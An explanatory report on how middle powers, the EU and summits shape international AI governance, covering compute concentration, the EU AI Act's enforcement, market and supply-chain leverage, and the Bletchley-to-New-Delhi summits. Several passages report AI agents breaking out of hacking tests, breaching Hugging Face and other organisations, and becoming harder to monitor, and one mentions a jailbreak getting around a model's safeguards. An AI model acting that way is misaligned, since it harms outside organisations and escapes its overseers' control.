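# The role of countries and institutions other than the United States and China in international AI dialogue

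## Who takes part in international AI dialogue, and through which channels?

International AI dialogue is a loose name for talks among governments, international organisations, companies and scientists about how to keep advanced artificial intelligence safe and who should set the rules for it. The talks became regular in 2023, when Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety. The United States and China build most of the leading systems, and in September 2026 they agreed to open their own channel. Many other states take part by hosting summits, testing models, passing laws and drafting the texts that others sign.

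Most of the talks concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, explaining a chemistry paper and operating a computer, whereas older AI systems each did a single job. Newer models quickly surpass the current frontier models, so a rule that names particular models soon goes out of date.

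Governments discuss three main kinds of danger from AI. The first is misuse, such as a person using a model to break into computer networks or to get help with a biological or chemical weapon. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot readily stop it. The third is accidents, such as when a system that helps run a bank or a power grid unintentionally fails. All three cross borders, because people reach models over the internet and the victims of an attack may live far from the company that built the tool. A government therefore cannot fully protect its citizens by regulating only its own companies.

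The danger became concrete in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic, another American developer, disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

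### How concentrated is AI development?

According to *Capability club*, an article the European Council on Foreign Relations published shortly before India's AI summit in February 2026, the United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. The article also reports that together they released 73 cutting-edge AI models in 2024, while the rest of the world released 13.

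The 90% figure appears to come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, which compiled data on about 500 machines. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset and China had 15%. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, though Pilz and colleagues believed the split between countries was broadly representative. They also warned that a machine's location does not necessarily show who uses it, since customers can rent many of the machines remotely.

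A newer estimate, published by the research group Epoch AI on its page *Geopolitics of AI* and dated October 2026, puts the combined share lower. It is based on customs records and data on domestic chip production. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for everyone else, compared with 10% in the older data. The older data counts known supercomputers, while the newer estimate follows chips through trade, so the difference doesn't show that the rest of the world is catching up.

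Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the computing power of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, but this estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up about a third of China's total by Epoch AI's median estimate. A data centre in France or India may therefore belong to an American firm. Most countries have no data centre suitable for advanced AI development. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, cites University of Oxford research that found such facilities in only 32 countries.

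Counts of AI models show a similar pattern but are less reliable. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, lists 50 "notable" models from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Stanford HAI's web summary of the chapter gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China. In both counts, the ratio of American to Chinese models is about five to three.

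The counts change because Epoch AI, which supplies the data, selects models by hand and keeps adding older ones. It chooses them for technical advances, historical significance or frequent citation. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025) counted only 40 American, 15 Chinese and 3 European models for 2024, the same year as ECFR's figures. If ECFR used a later version of the same database, that would explain much of the gap.

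A country can build notable or large models without being at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Large Scale Models by Country*, a running total of models trained with very large amounts of computation, lists 45 for the European Union and 42 for Britain. The United States accounts for over half of the total and China for a quarter.

Companies matter as much as countries in international AI dialogue. Industry produced more than 90% of the notable models of 2025, and universities almost none, according to Stanford HAI. A government that wants to know what a new model can do usually has to ask a private company, most often an American one, so company executives now take part in talks that would once have been left to diplomats.

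### What is a middle power?

Most of the other governments in these talks are called middle powers. Here, a middle power is a state that is less powerful than the United States and China but can still influence international outcomes, alone or with others. The limits of the category are disputed.

The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traces the idea of a middle power to Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian diplomat, who wrote of states strong enough to stand on their own. Herbert Evatt, Australia's external affairs minister, revived it at the founding of the United Nations for countries whose resources and geographic position made them important to security in their region. Gareth Evans, a later Australian foreign minister, describes middle powers as states that cannot impose their preferences on the world or even their region but, unlike minor states, have the diplomatic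 means to influence particular fields and a record of using them.

There is no agreed list of middle powers. Carnegie suggests that the term could cover most members of the G20, a group of large economies, apart from the two superpowers. Several of those states would object to the label. India expects to become a great power, Brazil prefers "major" or "emerging" power, and France and Britain still hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council. People also disagree about whether the term describes a country's strength or its conduct. On the stricter view, a middle power must help solve shared problems and act independently, as "nobody's deputy sheriff" in Evans's phrase. This excludes Russia, regardless of its arsenal.

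The lists differ again for AI. Chatham House, a British think tank, uses the term for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in the AI race but still aim to influence how people develop, deploy and govern the technology. Almost any active government could meet this definition, because it is based on ambition. ECFR names the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. An earlier list, in Semafor's *The global AI race is increasingly multipolar* of December 2024, named the EU, South Korea and Japan, and included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates because of their capital and cheap energy. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* instead uses the term "AI bridge powers" for mid-sized economies that could build competitive frontier models if they pooled their resources.

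A coalition limited to democracies leaves out the Gulf states' money and energy, but one open to anyone with chips and capital will find it harder to agree on rules.

### Carney's speech at Davos

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, made the term "middle powers" fashionable on 20 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. Carney (2026) argued in *Davos 2026* that the old rules-based order was not coming back, because great powers had begun to use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons. In his view, a smaller country that negotiates alone with a dominant one does so from weakness and accepts what it is offered. He said middle powers should therefore act together, "because if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". He proposed "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different issues, rather than a standing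 bloc. Partners would not need to share every value.

Carney said little about AI in the speech, and only one sentence dealt with AI diplomacy. In it, he said that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that they would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (the giant cloud-computing companies). His concern there was dependence, and he did not mention dangerous models or how to control them. Others applied his argument to AI safety.

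The phrase caught on partly because of its timing. Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) noted that Carney's speech followed a year of American attacks on the alliance system, including open threats against Denmark, a NATO ally. It rated the speech the best account a Western head of government had yet given of how middle powers could cope. Berry and Shelton (2026), in *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'*, reported that the speech was widely praised but did not impress Donald Trump. Wooldridge (2026), who criticised the speech in *Carney’s Davos Speech Has a Big Hole in It*, conceded that Carney had been celebrated at Davos. Within weeks, ECFR was applying his argument to AI.

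Second-tier states also had both a motive and an opening, Carnegie points out, because Washington had given up its managerial role in world affairs and few countries wanted China to lead instead. Use of the label has since spread, but in September 2026, as one leader after another at the UN General Assembly called for cooperation, GZERO Media observed that nobody had yet clearly defined the concept or agreed on a strategy to go with it.

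### The channels

Governments have several ways to talk about AI, and most use more than one at once.

Bilateral talks, between two governments, are quick to arrange and can stay confidential, which suits sensitive subjects such as military AI or a hacking incident. For a smaller state, they have the weakness Carney described. According to ECFR, even Britain's "special relationship" with the United States began to erode when Washington used its technological dominance to demand concessions on trade and regulation.

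Minilateral groups bring together a small number of states for a shared purpose. Examples include the long-standing G7, made up of seven large industrial democracies, and the recent Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for AI and chips. Such groups can act without waiting for global agreement, and they may achieve more with a modest agenda. Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told GZERO Media that middle powers are more likely to succeed the narrower the issue they choose. However, a small group represents only its members, and countries outside it may see it as a bloc aimed at them.

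A multilateral forum is a standing body or recurring meeting of many states, such as the UN or the G20. Its texts carry more legitimacy because more countries helped shape them. But where a forum works by consensus, a single determined member can block or weaken a text. Companies sometimes appear in these forums as guests. GZERO Media reported that when France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026, leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face came to warn of the risks.

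Track 2 dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from different countries. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, for instance, Chinese and Western scientists meet to discuss the dangers of advanced systems. Diplomats call such talks track 1.5 when officials join in a private capacity. Because participants cannot commit their governments, they can try out ideas that their governments would not yet put forward, and can keep talking when official relations are bad.

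### From declarations to treaties

What comes out of these channels varies a good deal in force, and news reports often blur the differences.

A declaration states what its signatories believe or intend. It creates no legal duty, and a government that ignores it risks little more than embarrassment. The September Call and the Paris Call, two 2026 appeals for safer or better-controlled AI, are declarations.

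In a voluntary commitment, the signatory, often a company, promises to do a particular thing, such as test a model for dangerous abilities before release. Outsiders can check whether the signatory kept its promise if it publishes enough information, but regulators normally cannot enforce the promise itself.

Technical standards set out agreed methods or requirements, such as how an organisation should manage the risks of its AI systems. Engineers and officials write them in specialised bodies. Compliance is voluntary unless a law, contract or government purchasing rule requires it, in which case a standard can matter more than a summit communiqué.

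A law binds the people and companies within a government's jurisdiction, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. That jurisdiction may extend abroad. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based.

A treaty is an agreement between states that is binding under international law on those that ratify it. A state ratifies a treaty by formally consenting to it, after any approval its constitution requires. The treaty places duties on governments, which must then usually pass laws to make companies comply. No world police force enforces treaties, so much depends on verification, the ways one party can check that another is keeping the agreement.

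### The main forums

Most forums that include both the United States and China cannot bind either country. The UN Security Council can issue binding decisions, but either country can veto them. The bodies with the strongest legal powers over AI are European, and neither country is a member.

| Forum | Members | United States and China | What it can decide | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
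| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Both | Resolutions; new UN panels and dialogues | No, apart from internal UN matters |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent | Both, with vetoes | Measures on peace and security | Yes, all UN members, if it so decides |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | Open to both | A summary by its co-chairs | No |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Both | Leaders' declarations, by consensus | No |
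| AI summits | Governments that the host invites | Both have attended | Declarations that each government may sign or refuse | No |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain, United States; the EU takes part | United States only | Statements and voluntary codes for companies | No |
| OECD | Mostly high-income democracies | United States only | Recommendations, including its AI Principles | Not through recommendations |
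| BRICS | Ten emerging economies, including Brazil, India and Russia | China only | Leaders' declarations | No |
| The evaluation network (national AI safety institutes) | Includes Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and the EU | United States only | Shared methods and joint tests | No |
| ISO and IEC (standards bodies) | National standards organisations | Both | Technical standards | Only where a law or contract requires them |
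| Council of Europe | 46 European states | Neither; the United States is an observer | Treaties, some open to outside states | Yes, states that ratify |
| European Union | 27 states | Neither | Laws for its market | Yes, including foreign firms that sell there |

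## What leverage do countries have if they do not build the leading models?

A country without a frontier developer may still control something that frontier developers need, such as customers, electricity, money or a part that only one factory makes. It can set conditions for access. How far a developer will go to meet them depends on how easily it can do without that country and on how much the country would lose in a dispute. The European Union has gone furthest in turning this kind of leverage into law.

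### What the EU's AI Act requires of a foreign developer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the same duties on every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whether it is based in California, Hangzhou or Paris. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, so that regulators have someone within their jurisdiction to deal with.

The EU AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators and for the companies that build products on the model. Developers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The summary duty also applies to models released under free and open-source licences, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. These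 duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then.

Further duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) gives the main test: whether training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The amount of computation used in training is a limited measure of what a model can do, so the test is rough, but a developer can work out the figure before training ends.

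Developers above the threshold must notify the Commission, the EU's executive arm. They must then address the risk that their model helps someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, as well as the risks of loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, says in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that outside experts must also test very capable models and that developers must keep monitoring a model after its release. Developers must also report serious incidents.

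A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies a ready-made way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral signed it. X accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

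### What the Commission can do

The Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring the duties on general-purpose models during the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

The European Commission normally enforces the AI Act in steps, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a request for information as the first, made before any formal proceedings. The request must state its legal basis, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the answer leaves too much unclear, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can then require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

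A further regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out procedural details. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers the technical means a developer must use to give evaluators access to its model, how the Commission picks independent experts, and the developer's right to see the file and respond in writing before a fine. Businesses that build on someone else's model can also complain to the AI Office about its developer, and whistleblowers have a separate tool.

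The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion, for example, could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

For the larger company, €600 million is about eleven days' sales. A fast-growing developer might accept such a fine. Losing the right to offer its model in the EU would hurt more. If the EU brought in a fifth of its revenue, the company would lose €4 billion a year.

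### What the Commission has done so far

The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the regulator, gives the date as 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives it as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported on the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

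Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One went to more than 30 developers that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office about compliance. The other covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

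After the summer's hacking incidents, the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on Friday 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

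In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people as saying that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials had sent requests for information and were assessing the replies.

The Commission has made wide use of its mildest powers, and nobody has reported a fine or a forced withdrawal under these rules. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes officials who count it as a success that the law has made developers hand over information. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not give details, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the information is.

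### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Whether the EU's AI Act covers testing matters for the OpenAI and Anthropic cases because the agents broke out during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Some lawyers agree that the Act applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

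The Commission reads the law more broadly. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules would not be applied to testing itself, but would take effect once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could also treat the breakouts as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

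No court has yet ruled on either theory. If judges reject them, the Commission could act against a dangerous model once it was on sale but would have little power over what happened in the laboratory beforehand. A foreign developer could then cause damage in Europe with a model it had never offered there.

### What weakens the EU's position

Staffing is the most obvious constraint. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The whole AI Office employs around 125. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University. Benifei still considers the staff far too small for the risks. An open letter from several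 campaign groups, summarised by Uuk, complains that the strictest duties rest largely on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU has little capacity to check those declarations.

Washington can also deter enforcement by threatening retaliation. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate law on digital markets, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. An EU official anonymously admitted to the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that Europe's dependence on American technology might make the bloc hesitate to use its full powers. Developers presumably know this too, and they will change little in response to a threat that they do not expect the EU to carry out.

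### South Korea's law

South Korea has a national AI law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. According to Il Foglio's *Le medie potenze possono salvare la governance dell'intelligenza artificiale*, its main requirements are human oversight of "high-impact" systems and clear labels on AI-generated content. High-impact systems are those used in fields such as health care and hiring, where mistakes can seriously harm people.

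Like the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to foreign companies whose services affect people in the country. The largest of these companies must appoint a local representative if they have no office there. The law also sets safety requirements for models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold.

The penalties are much weaker. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. No frontier developer would change a model to avoid a fine that small. The law's influence depends instead on companies wanting to keep good relations with the government of a rich country whose people use AI heavily.

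### Why a coalition has more market power

Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomatic platform AI Safety Connect, argued in Il Foglio that middle powers have more influence than they think. He thinks frontier companies will meet common standards to reach the billions of users in the EU, India, Brazil and other large markets.

Suppose that a group of countries requires independent evaluation of every new model before release, and that the tests and delay would cost a developer with €20 billion in revenue about €2 billion a year. The developer will accept the condition if leaving those countries' markets would cost it more than complying.

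Suppose a developer has €20 billion in revenue and complying with a demand would cost it €2 billion. If a single country that provides 4% of that revenue (€800 million) makes the demand, it fails, because the developer would save money by leaving. The developer would comply if the demand came from a bloc that provides 30% (€6 billion). The break-even point is 10% of revenue, which few countries reach by themselves.

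The calculation slightly overstates the coalition's leverage, because a company that leaves a market also stops paying to serve it. Profit is therefore a better measure than revenue. If half of the developer's revenue is profit, the single country is worth €400 million to it and the bloc €3 billion. The outcome is the same, but the break-even share rises to 20%.

The coalition also depends on each member trusting the others not to make a separate deal. Suppose that members with half of the bloc's sales drop the requirement in exchange for early access to a new model. The remaining 15% is worth €1.5 billion in profit, which is less than the cost of complying, so the developer can now afford to leave.

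The billions of users Miailhe cites may be worth less to developers than they seem, since many use free or cheap versions. A developer can also keep selling older models in a market and withhold only the newest, which gives up far less revenue than leaving altogether. All of this assumes that the developer is free to decide where it sells.

### Chip equipment and components

A small country can have much more power over hardware, because only one or two companies make some parts. ASML, a Dutch company, is the world's only producer of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. Japanese companies lead in the light-sensitive chemicals for this process and in the equipment that spreads them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that the American company Nvidia designs. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South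 Korean, make most of the fast memory that sits next to the processor.

Governments exercise this power through export licences. If the Netherlands refuses a licence for an ASML machine, the buyer has no other supplier, so the Netherlands does not need a coalition to block the sale.

The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 it and Japan began to require licences for further types of equipment. As a result, Chinese manufacturers have had to make their best chips with older machines, which takes more steps and produces more faulty chips. But the Dutch and Japanese governments acted after long pressure from Washington, so the controls are better evidence of American influence over these suppliers than of independent Dutch or Japanese policy on AI.

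Countries in the chip supply chain would find it much harder to use the same power to demand safety conditions from American developers. ASML's machines contain American technology, including a light source made in California, and the United States claims authority under its export law over many foreign products that depend on such technology. The American military protects Japan and South Korea, and Taiwan relies on American weapons and support. TSMC would lose its most important customers if Taiwan's government cut them off.

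Withholding equipment is also slow. Existing data centres would keep running, so a ban on new machines might not affect AI models for years. Meanwhile, the United States could expand its own production, as it is already doing with TSMC's factories in Arizona.

China can also retaliate when these governments use their leverage against it. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers began to run short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The chips were cheap and had no role in frontier AI, but the dispute showed how quickly a supplier further along the chain can put pressure on another supplier.

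### Capital and energy

The Gulf states can offer AI developers large amounts of capital, as well as land and power for very large data centres. Their state funds can invest billions without needing a quick return. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in OpenAI and in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors.

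In principle, an investor or host can ask for something in return, such as a share of the computing power, early access to models or a say in how the developer manages risk. The Gulf states, however, have mostly sought chips and a place in the industry. A minority shareholder rarely has much control over safety decisions, and a developer with many willing investors can refuse money with unwelcome terms.

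The Gulf states have money and electricity, but they also depend on the United States, because their data centres are of little use without American chips. In November 2025 Washington approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two Gulf companies, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. G42 had earlier agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as it sought American partners.

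Gulf energy is most valuable when developers cannot get power quickly at home. If American utilities connect new data centres faster, the advantage shrinks.

### Minerals and data-centre sites

Chips and data centres need gallium, copper, rare earths and other minerals, many of them from countries with no large AI industry. Their governments can tax or limit exports, or require foreign companies to process the ore locally. Indonesia required local processing of nickel, a battery metal, by banning exports of raw ore in 2020. Foreign companies, most of them Chinese, then built smelters there.

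The Indonesian ban brought in factories, but it is a poor model for influencing AI safety. Refining is often a tighter bottleneck than mining, and China controls the refining of many of these minerals. For example, it produces nearly all of the world's refined gallium and has required licences to export it since 2023. A country that mines ore but sends it to China for processing has little control over who receives the finished material. High prices also encourage buyers to open mines elsewhere, though this can take a decade or more. Pax Silica exists partly because the United States is looking for other suppliers.

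Countries that host data centres have more direct authority. They grant planning permission, connect sites to the grid and can inspect them. Ireland, where data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, shows that hosts can set demanding conditions. After years of restrictions around Dublin, its regulators now expect large new data centres to provide their own generation or storage.

Those conditions protect the Irish grid. Rules about which models a company may train or run would be harder to impose, because the company could move the work to another country without moving the building. Many governments compete for the investment, and American companies own most of the chips. A host could still be useful to an international agreement, since inspectors would need its permission to check how a site uses its computing power.

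### The June 2026 restriction

Market leverage works only if the supplier is allowed to sell. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to Biswas in *Anthropic 'abruptly' disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

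Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains why a narrower response would have been difficult. Under export law, letting a foreigner use controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export. Many customers reach the models through software that sends requests automatically, and a foreign employee or contractor may be using that software.

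National Law Review calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Officials worried that a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, might let Fable 5 users get forbidden help with hacking. Anthropic replied that the flaws the technique exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find similar ones without a jailbreak. According to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*, the company said that applying the same standard to everyone would in effect stop all new frontier releases. British users were not exempted, even though Britain's AI safety institute had helped test Fable 5 before its launch.

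Five days later the restriction overshadowed the G7 summit in France, where leaders had invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch. In a report carried by KSAT, Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that Washington now recognised the danger of frontier models, but described the response as "strictly nationalist". He said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best systems to itself. He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government suddenly cut off access, and promised more money for France's own industry. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, told the gathering that democracies needed to build the second most capable AI as well as the first.

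Anthropic had promised only to restore access as soon as possible. The effects on European regulators lasted well beyond the summit. The EU could not test Mythos for months, The New Indian Express reports, and an EU official acknowledged that the same thing could happen again. By August the Commission had a legal right to demand access to models on its market, but a developer under an American order might have to break either American or EU law.

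In the earlier example, a bloc that provided 30% of a developer's revenue could make it pay for safety tests because leaving would cost more. If the US government bans exports of the model, the developer has to leave no matter how much revenue it loses. The EU can keep out a model that fails its tests, but it has no comparable power to make the US government allow exports.

Macron's warning does point to a longer-term harm to the United States. Foreign customers who fear another sudden cut-off have a reason to pay for a less capable model they can rely on, and foreign governments have a reason to subsidise one. That harm would build over years, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access the same day.

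## What have the AI summits and the G7 produced?

Governments that cannot force a foreign developer to change its practices can try to persuade it, and since 2023 they have done so most visibly at a series of AI summits. Each host invites the guests, sets the agenda and leads the drafting of the final text, so the summits' focus has changed from host to host. Meanwhile, the G7 has run a less prominent process in which developers publicly describe how they manage risk.

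### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted Britain to become the home of global AI safety regulation. Britain could not outspend the United States or China on AI, but no other government had yet focused on the most extreme risks. The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the summit's aim as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI.

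Sunak invited China despite objections from within his own party, and both China and the United States signed the summit's declaration. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU, among them Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not. They were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

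The countries that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration warned of AI's risks but made only modest commitments. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, develop their own policies at home and meet again in 2024. Each government could classify risks according to its national circumstances. The declaration also covered closing the digital divide and helping developing countries build AI skills, which were minor themes in 2023 but dominated the summit in New Delhi.

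On the second day, a smaller group without China met to discuss testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The governments accepted a growing role in making sure outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release. They also planned to share the results, where safe, with other countries where the developer would offer the model.

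Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit to test the next generation of models. It also announced a report on the state of the science led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as ministers told the UK Parliament afterwards. That project became the International AI Safety Report.

In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had not yet given the institute access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The Bletchley statement set no deadline for access and no penalty for refusing it.

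### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit together, largely by video. It kept the series going until France could hold a full-sized meeting, and it let South Korea, home to the AI developers Naver and Samsung, help set the agenda. That agenda was already broader than Bletchley's. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) lists its three themes as safety, innovation and inclusivity.

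The leaders' text had only 11 signatories. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The same 11 had discussed testing at Bletchley. In an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK Government, 2024), they agreed to coordinate their scientific work, a step toward the evaluation network.

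Ministers from a larger group met the next day and made the most ambitious promise of the summit series. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. They would decide together when a model's abilities, such as helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon, would pose a severe risk without proper safeguards. Chinese officials took part in the session, but China did not sign.

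The governments meant to bring proposals for these thresholds to the next summit, in France. The statement that came out of Paris contained none.

Sixteen companies also made safety promises at the Seoul summit, and these promises mattered more than either government text.

### Paris, February 2025

Emmanuel Macron wanted to show that France and the rest of Europe could be a place to build AI as well as regulate it. His government called the Paris meeting the AI Action Summit, invited India to co-chair it, and used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, noted that the rhetoric at the summit stressed the benefits of AI over its risks.

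The final statement called for AI that is open, inclusive and ethical. According to an AFP report carried by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, 61 countries signed it, including China, France and India. The signatories also wanted to prevent a few companies from dominating the market and supported a new observatory for AI's energy use under the International Energy Agency.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the third summit's statement. J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government, which had started the series over extreme risks, had a nearly opposite complaint. It said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions of national security.

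Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and urged the next summit to move faster on security risks, but the next host had other priorities.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India's summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The Indian government wanted to attract investment and speak for countries that use AI without building the leading models. The newsletter article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes an ambition to act as a counterweight to the United States and China.

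About 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*. News reports give different numbers of signatories to the declaration, mainly because the total grew and some reporters counted organisations as countries. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives 86 countries and two international organisations at the close of the summit. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91, including the two organisations, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

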